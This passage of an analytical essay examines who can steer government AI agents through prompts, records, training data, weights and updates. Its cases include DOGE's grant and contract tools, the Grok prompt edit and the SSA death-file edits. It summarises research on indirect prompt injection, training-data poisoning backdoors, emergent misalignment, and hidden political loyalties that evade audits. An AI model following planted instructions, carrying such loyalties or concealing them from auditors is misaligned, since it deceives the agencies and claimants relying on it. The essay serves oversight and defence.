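It is uncertain how much of this depended on ChatGPT, because Fox and Cavanaugh might have cancelled most of the grants without any AI. McDonald testified that the aim was to "start afresh" with "a clean slate", and Wolfson said that Fox and Cavanaugh made it clear they also wanted to cut grants simply because they did not fit the new administration's priorities. Their power to cancel grants came from political backing rather than from the prompt. ChatGPT was also not an agent here, since it did not end grants or send letters, and people compiled every list.

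The prompt replaced the judgment of the agency's own staff, who had already marked those grants "not applicable". Repeating one standard question down a spreadsheet gave DOGE a written reason to cancel them anyway, without asking the staff again. If McMahon is right that Fox and Cavanaugh were in charge, two people were enough to end over 1,400 grants, or three if they needed McDonald's permission to use his name. The law meant the chair to make such decisions, but in practice he could not even block them on his own.

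The prompt also became evidence against the people who wrote it. At first the government gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. After McMahon ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more, and she could then quote the exact test that DOGE had applied to each grant. Reconstructing the reasoning of a few dozen individual officials would have been much harder. Written instructions can make an agency easier to hold to account than it was when staff made the decisions, if the agency keeps every version and a court or auditor can obtain them.

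### The contract tool at Veterans Affairs

DOGE's second project applied the same method to more documents. An executive order in February 2025 gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and pays benefits for veterans, had about 76,000. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code of DOGE's AI tool for the job and interviewed its author, Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care. He started on 17 March and finished a first version on his second day, using AI to help write the code. The tool labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning that the department could do without them.

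The tool's prompts told a model first to extract basic facts, such as a contract's number and value, and then to decide whether the contract was munchable. ProPublica reviewed the prompts with outside experts and found that at both stages the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the department was already paying for. The experts said OpenAI's models could take in more than 50 times as much text. The first pages of a contract often contain little about the work. The model also misread contract values, putting about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000.

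Two instructions had more influence than everything else in the prompt: to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, and to flag services that the department's own staff could provide. Nearly every explanation the model gave mentioned direct patient care in some form, and for a third of the flagged contracts, part of the reason was that staff could supposedly do the work. The model flagged office internet connections as several layers removed from patients. It also flagged the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which nurses use to move patients who cannot move themselves. It had failed to extract any facts about that contract, so it treated the work as administrative by default and marked it "munchable".

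The prompt's history also shows that someone can push thousands of results in one direction by adding text, without retraining the model or persuading the department's contract officers. Lavingia thinks he added one passage, which gave the model extra guidance on what to flag, after a DOGE colleague looked at the results of an earlier version and complained that it was not aggressive enough. ProPublica found that every clarification prompted by a past mistake dealt with contracts the model should have flagged but didn't. Even honest edits can tilt the results if the editors look for only one kind of error.

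The department defended the tool, and its press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review a "commonsense precedent". He told ProPublica that the department cancels or shrinks a contract only after multiple reviews by its employees, including contracting experts and senior staff. Lavingia said that no contract ended without human review and that staff corrected the wrong values. He said he would never recommend that anyone run his code and simply follow its output.

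Some evidence supports the department's account. It said it had ended nearly 600 contracts, far fewer than the 2,000 or more on Lavingia's list, so at that point its reviewers had not cancelled everything the tool flagged. ProPublica could confirm only about two dozen cancellations among the flagged contracts, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research, and nobody outside the department knows whether the tool was the reason for them. But many employees said the process was too opaque for them to see who made the final decisions. In an earlier round, before Lavingia arrived, DOGE had sometimes given staff only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited them to 255 characters.

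Human reviewers can have very different amounts of power. At the humanities endowment, the person whose signature appeared on the letters objected and was overruled. At Veterans Affairs, by the department's account, several people with relevant knowledge could take a contract off the list. If that account is right, the author of the prompt could decide which contracts were flagged but could not cancel one alone. If an AI agent had been able to cancel the contracts itself, he could have ended more than 2,000 with the same prompt. Whether a flag leads directly to a cancellation is also a policy setting, so whoever controls it decides whether reviewers can stop a cancellation.

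### Grok's instructions in May 2025

The third case involved no government agency, but it is the only one in which somebody changed the instructions of an AI system that was already answering the public on its own. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to users of the social network X. In mid-May 2025 it began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Someone who asked why business software is hard to replace might get an answer that turned to attacks on farmers.

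On 15 May, in a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's existing review process for prompt changes. xAI did not identify the person, disclose the new wording or explain how the change got past review. When users asked, Grok's replies attributed it to a "rogue employee", but a chatbot can generate a confident account of its own prompt without any information about who edited it.

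xAI's procedures did not allow any single employee to change Grok's instructions, but somebody was able to, and xAI's statement gives no sign that the person needed help. An agency that counted only people authorised to edit the instructions as holders of control would have missed this person.

Users found the problem because the edit was clumsy. The same subject appeared in many public threads, where journalists could compare screenshots. Changing "half" to "three quarters" in a benefit agency's instructions would produce no such public evidence. Each claimant would get one plausible letter and could not see that 449 other people had received the same one that month. To notice the change, somebody would have to collect the refusals and compare them with earlier ones, or read the instructions.

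xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. It would add checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review. And it would have a team watching around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed. A benefit agency could copy all three, and a rule that two or more people must approve each edit would be a natural version of the second.

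The second remedy helps against a rogue employee, but much less against a minister. Schneier and Sanders worry about an edit that comes from the top, and reviewers who work for the minister may approve it because she wants it. Publication works better against such an edit because outside readers do not depend on her for their jobs, as long as the agents actually use the published text. An agency might still have an honest reason to keep some instructions private. After Lavingia posted his code online, contractors wrote to ask him how it worked, and some were trying to protect their contracts from being cut by the department. Benefit claimants could also learn which answers on the form lead to payment. But keeping the rules private to stop a few people from gaming them would also conceal any changes a minister had made.

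## The data the agents act on

Publishing an agent's instructions would not reveal every way of steering it, because the agent also depends on the records it fetches. Suppose the warehouse worker's agency publishes all its rules, including an uncontroversial one against paying people who have died. If somebody enters a false date of death in her record, the agent will refuse her claim even though it is following its instructions correctly.

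Official records are only one way in. Someone can also choose which databases the agent consults, or submit a document whose text the model mistakes for an instruction. Nobody needs access to the model for any of this, unlike corrupting its training data, which changes the weights. The number of people who can do it varies enormously:

| Way of changing the data | Who can usually do it | Whom it affects |
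| --- | --- | --- |
| Edit a single record | Many clerks | One person |
| Run a bulk update | A few technical staff | Thousands or millions of people |
| Link or leave out a database | A few managers and engineers | Everyone whose case depends on it |
| Submit a false or manipulative document | Anyone | Usually one person |

### One record or a million

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) issues the numbers that identify people to employers, banks and government, and pays pensions and disability benefits. Its main register, Numident, has a record for everyone who has applied for a number. When someone enters a date of death in Numident, software copies it to the Death Master File, which has more than 142 million records going back to 1899, according to KSL NewsRadio's *What we know about the Social Security Administration*.

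SSA OIG's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026) reports that the SSA recorded 5.6 million deaths in 2025 and found 12,504 of them, or 0.22%, to be wrong. Most wrong entries come from small mistakes, as when a clerk types the wrong number. A relative, a bank or another agency sometimes sends in a false report, so people without an account on the system can also cause a living person to be recorded as dead.

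A bulk update requires different editing rights. In early 2025 DOGE wanted dates of death entered for more than three million people who had none on record and would have been over 115. Jeremiah Schofield, then a senior SSA executive, later described the work in a whistleblower disclosure that two senators, Blumenthal and Warren (2026), attached to a letter. His group would have entered the dates by hand. Instead, colleagues screened the list for anyone who might still be alive, and the technology office then updated hundreds of thousands of records a night. The working group had planned to wait two to four weeks after a test run, in case living people complained, but the acting commissioner, Leland Dudek, told it to start at once.

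According to The Washington Post's *Trump administration overrode Social Security staff to list immigrants as dead*, employees had already warned managers in February that anybody with the right permissions could mark a person as dead without proof. Some worried that the administration might use the file against people the president disliked. Managers considered requiring more proof but did not.

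### Living immigrants in the death file

On 7 April 2025 Kristi Noem, the secretary of homeland security, sent the SSA two memos asking it to stop "suspected terrorists" and "convicted criminals" without legal status from using Social Security numbers. According to emails that the Social Security Administration (2025) later released, a colleague forwarded the department's message to Dudek at 6:52 that evening. At 7:28 Dudek wrote that the agency had no proper way to take a number back, so he ordered that the Death Master File become the "Ineligible Master File" and also include living people whom law enforcement considered ineligible for benefits. He added that their "financial lives" would be "terminated".

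The list arrived at 9:05 the next morning, according to emails released by Karangelen (2025), the SSA's acting freedom of information officer. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) said that everyone listed was on the terrorist watch list or had an FBI criminal record, and that it had just ended their parole, a temporary permission to stay in the country. The SSA's inspector general confirmed in a letter to a senator that the agency added 6,231 people at Dudek's direction (SSA OIG, 2025).

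Several officials objected. Schofield's office refused to enter the deaths, and the agency's lawyers told him that doing so without evidence would be illegal. His supervisor, Doris Diaz, agreed with him and said she would tell her superiors. She left the agency within two weeks, and Schofield believes she was forced out. Greg Pearre, who ran the agency's databases, told the chief information officer, Scott Coulter, that the plan was illegal and cruel and might declare the wrong people dead. The Washington Post reported that security guards walked Pearre out of the building two days after the names were entered. Dudek, too, had reportedly thought the plan illegal until Noem intervened.

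Coulter had come to the agency with DOGE. On 20 March a court temporarily barred DOGE members from the agency's personal data, and a week later he became chief information officer, which made him an SSA employee. The disclosure, which also draws on anonymous employees, describes an angry call in which he told senior technology staff that the White House kept phoning him about the list. He wanted the dates added that day and said he would otherwise give the screening to a DOGE employee. The staff had expected the screening to take at least a few days, but they finished by the next morning. They found about 40 people whose details did not match their Social Security numbers and, as directed, sent those records to a DOGE member at DHS. They never learned the outcome. Someone in the technology office, whom the disclosure does not identify, entered the same date of death for everyone, 8 March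 2025.

The White House said it was protecting citizens' benefits and repeated that everyone on the list had links to terrorism or crime, but it published no evidence. The list included a 13-year-old, a 14-year-old and two 16-year-olds. SSA employees checked some of the youngest people against the data they normally use to look for criminal records and found nothing.

Government agencies, employers, banks and landlords use the death file. The Commerce Department sells a version of it to other agencies and to private organisations such as banks and credit companies, as American Banker's *Changes to Social Security death list will affect banks* explains. One entry can therefore freeze a person's bank account, stop her benefits and prevent her from working legally, without anyone at the bank or the benefit office deciding anything about her.

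People on the list soon came to Social Security offices with driving licences and work permits. By 18 April the agency had reinstated more than 30 of them, according to Newser's *Immigrants Deemed Dead Show Up at SSA Offices* (2025). In early June it removed the false death entries for the whole group. Later that month it marked their records instead with a special indicator showing no current immigration status.

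An unnamed official told the New York Times that the new label would achieve the same goal by warning others that these people might not be eligible for services (KFF Health News, *Social Security ‘Resurrects’ Immigrants From Death List; Benefits Still Blocked*). Ten members of Congress complained that the label could still keep people from working or opening a bank account (Office of Rep. Linda T. Sánchez, *Sánchez, colleagues to Trump administration*, 2025). In August the inspector general said her auditors did not plan to look into the matter further.

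Schofield also alleges that DHS sent a second list of 2.7 million names in late April. A colleague checked 25 at random. The vast majority were US citizens or lawful permanent residents, only two needed a closer look, and none was dead. Schofield again refused. He says under oath that he then heard Jon Koval, a DOGE member who had moved to DHS, explain the purpose on speakerphone. People marked as dead would either find life so hard that they left the country, or go to a Social Security office for help and end up in detention. As far as Schofield knew when he retired in October 2025, the SSA had not marked the 2.7 million as dead.

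The case shows how few people a bulk edit needs, though AI agents played no part in it. Dudek gave the order, Coulter pushed it through, and perhaps a single employee ran the update. Schofield's office could not have stopped the edit by refusing, because the technology office could change the same register without it. The government would have needed the help of caseworkers across the country, and of many banks and employers, to cut off 6,231 people one case at a time.

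An agency could let clerks edit single records and require two offices to approve any update above, say, 100 records. The rule would also have to cover repeated small batches and the database administrators, whose accounts may let them bypass the normal software. In April, this rule would have given Schofield's office a veto, at least until somebody replaced him.

### Which databases the agent consults

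Someone can also change an agent's decisions by withholding records, without falsifying any. If the agent has access to monthly payroll data, it can check the warehouse worker's account of her lost shifts. If the agency gives it only the employer's statement, she appears to have resigned. An auditor who tested only the accuracy of the records the agent received would miss the omission.

Adding a database can change far more decisions than a list of 6,231 names can. In October 2026, the Social Security Administration announced in *Social Security Corrects Tens of Millions of Files* that it had corrected nearly 15% of all active Social Security numbers since President Trump returned to office. It had added 17 million dates of death, partly from State Department data. It had also filled in missing citizenship information on about 25 million records using SAVE, a DHS service for checking immigration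 status, and was changing the citizenship status on another 8.5 million.

Much of this is probably an improvement, because missing entries also cause mistakes, and other federal agencies and the states use these records to confirm who people are. But an error in the DHS data can now reach all of them through the SSA. The second list suggests that DHS can be badly wrong about people's status, although the list and SAVE may not share the same faults. The SSA says it has strengthened its controls against manual data entry errors, but its announcement mentions no new control on bulk updates, which can do much more damage.

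Linking databases also makes mistakes harder to detect. When two agencies keep separate records, a disagreement between the records can reveal a mistake. If one agency copies from the other, their records agree even when both are wrong. The UAE's policy of collecting data once would remove many of these disagreements.

Few people need to agree to a new data link. In the Dutch agencies, engineers needed only the approval of a minister or top manager to create one. Claimants would have trouble discovering that decision, because a refusal letter may include the reason for the refusal without listing every database the agent did or did not use.

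### Text that a model mistakes for an instruction

Claimants, employers and doctors send documents to a benefit agency. Because a model reads these documents alongside its instructions, it may treat a sentence in a letter as an order from the agency. Researchers call a deliberate attempt to cause this an indirect prompt injection. Ordinary benefit software doesn't have this weakness, because it treats the contents of a form only as data. A human caseworker who found a line in a letter telling her to approve the claim would probably ignore or report it.

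Models have become much better at ignoring instructions planted in the data they read, but none of the evidence shows that they always do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

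Results for newer models depend on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat but on 3.77% of those hidden in material the agent was processing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 worked in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2% of the time.

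Cheaper models can be much more vulnerable to attack, which matters to an agency with a tight budget and 10,000 claims a month. *INFUSE* (2026), a set of tests published in October, found that 19.6% of attacks worked on average, and 41.9% worked against a small Gemini model. Only 8.4% worked against Claude Haiku 4.5, but its success rate on its assigned task fell from 75% to about 53% when the material contained an attack. Hidden text can therefore disrupt an agent's work even when the agent does not follow it.

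Hiding instructions in claims is a poor way to control an agency. The agent starts afresh with each claim, so one hidden instruction will usually cause only one wrong decision. If 500 of the 10,000 monthly claims contained hidden instructions and 3% of those worked, the agency would decide 15 claims wrongly. That is a fraud problem, and a smaller one than the 450 refusals caused by changing "half" to "three quarters". However, the hidden text could also harm a former worker if an employer put it in its statement about them.

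The danger grows with the agent's permissions. If the agent can write to a shared register, one manipulated document might cause it to alter records that other agencies use. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that training has made these attacks much harder, but he still advises against using a model where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. An agency can reduce the risk by limiting the agent that reads the letters to proposing changes to a register, and having separate software or a person check them.

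### A dead claimant at the desk

A caseworker who meets someone recorded as dead can see that the person is alive. Nobody had told the staff of Schofield's office that the technology office had entered the deaths in April. They found out when local offices began calling to ask what to do about people who had come in but were recorded as dead.

If a living woman is wrongly recorded as dead, an AI agent that sees only her file reads the date of death and closes her claim. If she writes to complain, her message looks a lot like fraud, because she is using the identity of somebody recorded as dead. The agency could give the agent a rule for these cases, such as sending the claimant to an office to prove who she is, but that works only if the agency still has a staffed office.

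The human process isn't especially good either. Tom Kind, a 90-year-old retiree in Denver, lost his health cover and benefits when the SSA wrongly recorded him as dead, and he had to prove in an interview that he was alive. When SSA OIG examined the records of 175 people whose false death entries the agency had removed, it found that in 45% of cases staff had not properly documented why the entry was there or why they had removed it. The agency needs those reasons to work out what causes the errors, and an agent could record them every time.

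Agents could also check far more than clerks have time for. Before accepting a report of a death, an agent might look for recent wages, a tax return or a visit to a doctor. Ordinary record matching already finds errors. HeraldNet's *Comment*, an opinion column, describes an audit that compared California's death records with the SSA's. The audit found 245 dead people whose benefits somebody was still collecting, and 89 living people whom California had listed as dead. An agent could add evidence that is harder to match automatically, such as an employer's letter saying that the person was at work last week.

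A simple program could have stopped the April update, which recorded more than 6,000 people, from teenagers to people in their eighties, as having died on the same day. The agency had no death certificate for any of them.

When the agent checks matters, though, because a false death record soon creates evidence that seems to confirm it. The bank freezes the account, the employer stops paying wages, and after a month the woman's records show as little activity as those of someone who has died. An agent can still find signs that she is alive if it checks before the entry takes effect, but it may find none later, especially if the other databases it consults have copied the death from the first.

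With good data and early checks, agents could probably catch more honest mistakes than people do. A deliberate bulk edit is harder to prevent, because the person who orders it may also decide what happens to the warnings. SSA staff found about 40 mismatches in the first list, but they had to send them to a DOGE member at the department that had asked for the deaths to be recorded. An agent's warnings would be just as useless if they went to the same place. They would need to go to someone outside the chain of command that ordered the update, who could halt it while checking a sample. The sample could be small. Schofield's colleague checked only 25 of the 2.7 million names before concluding that something was badly wrong with the list.

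## Model weights and fine-tuning

An auditor can read an agent's rewritten instructions, and a caseworker can check a falsified record against the person at her desk, but a change to the model's weights leaves only a different set of numbers. Changing the weights also takes far more work, so a minister who only wants more refusals would probably have the instructions edited instead. Changing the weights is most useful to someone who wants to steer the agency but expects outsiders to read the instructions.

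### How training sets the weights

A language model starts with random weights and produces nonsense. During training, software shows it a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The software calculates the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A probability of 0.2 gives a loss of about 1.6, while a probability of 0.8 gives about 0.2. The software works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After billions or trillions of words, the model predicts text well. Developers then train it on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, which turns it into an assistant that follows instructions.

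Fine-tuning continues this process with a much smaller set of examples. Suppose the agency fine-tunes a model on 5,000 old claims and the decisions its caseworkers made. If whoever selects the claims takes most of them from an unusually strict year, the model will probably refuse claims more often. Every example is genuine, and nobody has written a rule that a court could strike down. The change can also spread to claims unlike any of the 5,000, because the same weights produce every answer.

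Even experts cannot read a model's reasons from its weights, because no single weight contains a rule such as "more than half". Comparing two versions of a model shows which weights differ, possibly billions of them, but not which claims will now be decided differently. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that security tools can flag altered code in ordinary software, but corrupted training examples leave no obvious trace in the finished model. An auditor can test the model and also examine its training records.

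### Renting, downloading or customising a model

The people who can change the weights depend on how the agency gets its model:

| Arrangement | Who can change the weights | Who would know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial model reached over a network | The supplier's staff | The supplier. The agency sees only how the model behaves |
| Downloadable model on the agency's own servers | Anyone who can write to the model's files | Anyone who compares the files with the published originals |
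| Model fine-tuned for the agency | Whoever runs the training or chooses the examples | The people who did the training, and anyone allowed to test the result |

Neither an agency that rents a commercial model nor its minister can change the model's weights without the supplier's help. The model's many other customers offer some protection, since they would probably notice if it became generally less honest, but they would not notice a change that appeared only in benefit claims. Anthropic's safety roadmap, updated in October 2026, describes a prototype that checks whether a model's output comes from a particular set of weights. If suppliers offered customers such a check, an agency could confirm that it was still using the model it had tested, but not that the model was sound to begin with.

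Once an agency has downloaded a model, the maker cannot alter that copy. The agency can check that its files match the published ones by comparing their digital fingerprints, short codes that change if the files change. But control over the copy moves to the agency's own engineers, who could fine-tune or replace the model. In a small technical team, an engineer who can do this may also be the one who checks the fingerprints.

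Fewer outsiders monitor or test a customised model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes Claude Gov, a group of models with extra training for national security work that, among other things, makes them refuse fewer requests. They run on classified cloud networks, and Anthropic was not monitoring their use at the time. Anthropic had evaluated the version based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved roughly like the ordinary model, but it listed the alignment of the other versions as unknown. It had not evaluated the other models fine-tuned by Anthropic or its customers, and it described their use as limited. These gaps are not evidence of tampering, but an agency with a customised model may have to do its own testing.

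### How few corrupted documents it takes

People without access to the weights may still influence them through the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that data, which would make the largest models the hardest to corrupt. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

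Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents into the training data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Here, the trigger was a certain phrase and the behaviour was producing gibberish. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

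Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned a model with eight billion weights to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. How well this worked depended mainly on the number of corrupted examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

These results do not show that an outsider could take over a benefit agency with 250 web pages. Teaching a model to favour one employer's account of why people left would probably be harder than teaching it to produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in early training survives the later stages that make a model a safe assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

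The agency's own fine-tuning data is the more worrying target. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get such data from outside contractors, and a single contractor could easily supply a few hundred of the 5,000 old claims. Outsiders have also tampered with a real model's training data. In 2025, according to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later let users get around the model's safeguards.

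### Narrow training that spreads

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on code with security holes, and it began to misbehave in conversations that had nothing to do with code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the effect largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course. The examples were almost identical, so the difference seems to have come from the intention they implied.

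The 2026 paper attributes this to a pattern of internal activity that exists in a model before any fine-tuning and corresponds to a kind of bad character. Harmful examples from four unrelated subjects all strengthened the pattern. The rate of broad misbehavior was 27.7% after ordinary harmful fine-tuning, and zero when the researchers blocked the pattern during fine-tuning. Adding the pattern to a model that had had no harmful training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Other researchers still disagree about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) calls the question open, though it reports that the effect holds across model families, sizes and training methods, even when fine-tuning adds very little to the weights.

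An agency could cause this problem by accident. If it fine-tuned a model on thousands of old decisions in which caseworkers had wrongly refused people, the model might also become careless or dishonest in other tasks, such as writing letters to claimants. That is an inference, because these experiments did not use benefit claims. Testing the model before fine-tuning might help. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could predict which test questions it would answer badly afterwards.

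The same effect makes secret tampering riskier for the person doing it, because a model trained to cheat one group of claimants may start behaving badly where everyone can see it.

### The fear of a hidden loyalty

A model has a hidden loyalty if it has been trained to serve one party covertly while appearing to follow its stated rules. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) and compare such a model to a human spy. They focus mainly on future AI that outperforms human experts and is widely used by governments and armies.

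They think an executive at a leading AI company is the most likely to try this, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign state might also try. The executive would first replace his engineers with AI systems that obey him, then have those systems build the hidden loyalty into the next model. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors. By the time a government bought one, its auditors might miss the loyalty because they had weaker AI than the company, or too little access to the model and its training data.

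The scheme would need almost no human accomplices. A minister who wanted to edit the instructions would need an administrator's help, but this scheme would not. Everyone at the agency could be honest, and the person steering the agency might not work for the government.

In April 2025, Davidson and his co-authors concluded that it would be very difficult to put a hidden loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. Training a model to deceive its users had taken a great deal of technical work, and the resulting deception was basic and easy to discover. The many engineers who work on a prominent model might ask what an unexplained training run was for, and the company's logs and evaluations give them further chances to catch a hidden loyalty.

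That protection weakens as AI takes over the engineers' work. Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, including those that develop AI. Banerjee and Aarne think another obstacle is that current models lack the awareness of their situation, the intelligence and the independence to scheme for someone over a long period, though models may gain these abilities soon.

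The closest known case in a widely used model may have been an accident. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, describes a leading model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI, the model's developer, said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of its own origins, according to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*.

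A slight tendency to doubt claimants from one town would be enough to steer a benefit agency, even if the model was not scheming. Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias the least worrying kind of tampering because standard evaluations detect it fairly easily, but those evaluations are unlikely to cover one town's unemployment claims. The agency could check for this itself by running 1,000 old claims through the model twice, changing only the address, and comparing the decisions. This test works well only if the agency guesses the right detail to change.

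### Whether auditors can find one

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how well auditors could detect a hidden loyalty in a model. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of downloadable models, to favour a particular politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations designed to bring it out, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

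The auditors could exchange text with the models but not look inside them. Lamerton and Roger tried five techniques, including direct questions and starting the model's answer for it, and collected 30 responses per technique from each model. When the auditor did not know which politician the model served, none of the techniques revealed the loyalty, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation triggered it. An automated auditing program did no better. When the auditor knew the politician, the most successful technique revealed the loyalty in 17% of responses.

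That could still be useful to an agency, because the same techniques produced no false alarms on the original models. A single hit would justify an investigation, and few people are likely to want control of a benefit system. But the success rate fell to about 3% or less when the harmful examples made up only a small part of the training data, as they probably would in a real attack.

Checking the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate 100 randomly chosen training conversations by how worrying they looked. When one conversation in eight was corrupted, seven received the highest rating, and five of those were corrupted. When one in 32 was corrupted, three received the highest rating, and one of those was corrupted. The researchers warn that an attacker could craft examples that look harmless.

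The experiment also showed that training a hidden loyalty into a model takes effort. The full training set had about 60,000 conversations, whereas a simple backdoor in the same kind of model needed fewer than 1,000 examples. The loyalty was also less reliable in conversations that differed from its training. But Lamerton and Roger largely avoided side effects that might expose a tamperer, such as the loyalty spreading to other politicians, which happened in 19% of tests with a cruder version of their training.

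In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing on a wider range of behaviours. They made 56 versions of a model with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, from flattery to a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each version and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The agent's best tool, which had a second model write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%, but most of the gain disappeared on the models that were hardest to audit. Tools for looking inside the models helped less. The investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger model might do better.

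Anthropic (2025) trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams of researchers to find it. The three teams that had the model and its training data succeeded, partly by finding the few documents that revealed the objective. The fourth team failed; it could only send the model messages. An agency that rents a commercial model usually has the same limited access as the fourth team. If it pays for fine-tuning, it can ask for every training example as a condition of the contract.

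### How many people can reach the weights

RAND, an American research organisation, calls the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels, which rank a developer's defences by the attackers they should be able to stop, from amateurs to the most capable states. An agency cannot learn from the levels how many people at its supplier can reach the weights. The levels mainly cover theft, and Banerjee and Aarne found no comparable framework for tampering.

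In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for the weights of its strongest models, including a two-person rule. According to its February 2026 report, a second employee must approve each request for access. The appendix on these controls doesn't give the number of employees involved, and Anthropic removed part of its description of the two-person rule for public safety reasons.

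Nobody outside the company can say how much protection the rule gives without knowing how many employees can request or approve access. If 50 employees could request access and approve one another's requests, any two of them could gain access together, and blocking it would require 49 to refuse. The real number could be much smaller or larger. Copies of the weights also run on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so a full count would have to include any of their staff who can access the weights.

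Anthropic also says its protections do not cover "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. These are the people best placed to change a model, but the change would still have to pass through testing and release, where more colleagues might notice it. Two people with access are therefore not necessarily enough to put an altered model into an agency.

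A rule about access to the weights also does not cover everyone who can influence them, such as contractors who prepare training data and never need to open the files. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key to Anthropic's models and used them outside their assigned work. The access stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it in April 2026 from an outside tip, not from its own monitoring. Nobody took any weights, and the report does not accuse the contractors of corrupting data.

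Mistakes have also affected training itself. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, lists an incident in which the company trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Anthropic found and disclosed the problem, which is a good sign. But this error got past the checks by accident, and an insider who wanted to corrupt a model would be trying to avoid them.

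Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027 and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI models. It has stopped a routine review of sampled training data because the review found nothing that its existing checks had missed. Stopping the review is a reasonable way to save staff time if those checks are good, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether they are, and in Lamerton and Roger's experiment the loyalty was easiest to find in the training data.

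Approval rules are weakest against a company's most senior executives. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that the law treat "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification" of a model's weights as a critical safety incident. But a change ordered by a chief executive might count as authorised under the company's own procedures and so fall outside this definition. Forethought recommends security measures that also bind senior executives, along with outside audits of the model, its training data and its training code.

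Twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A government choosing among these companies could ask each how many people can access the weights, how many can alter the training data, and whether the chief executive needs anyone's approval.

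## Software and model updates

New model weights affect a benefit agency's work only once its AI agents start using them. The weights arrive through the same update pipeline as new software and instructions. A corrupted model has to pass the same checks as a legitimate improvement, so the number of people who could stop it depends on who runs those checks.

### How an update reaches the next claim

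Suppose the company that supplies the agency's model wants it to read employers' letters more accurately. Its developers write the change, which for a model usually means new training examples or a new way of scoring answers. The update then goes through roughly these steps, though companies differ in the details:

| Step | Who can insert or alter something | Who can approve, delay or reverse it | What the agency can see |
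| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing | The developers, and outsiders who supply data or code | The developers' manager | Usually nothing |
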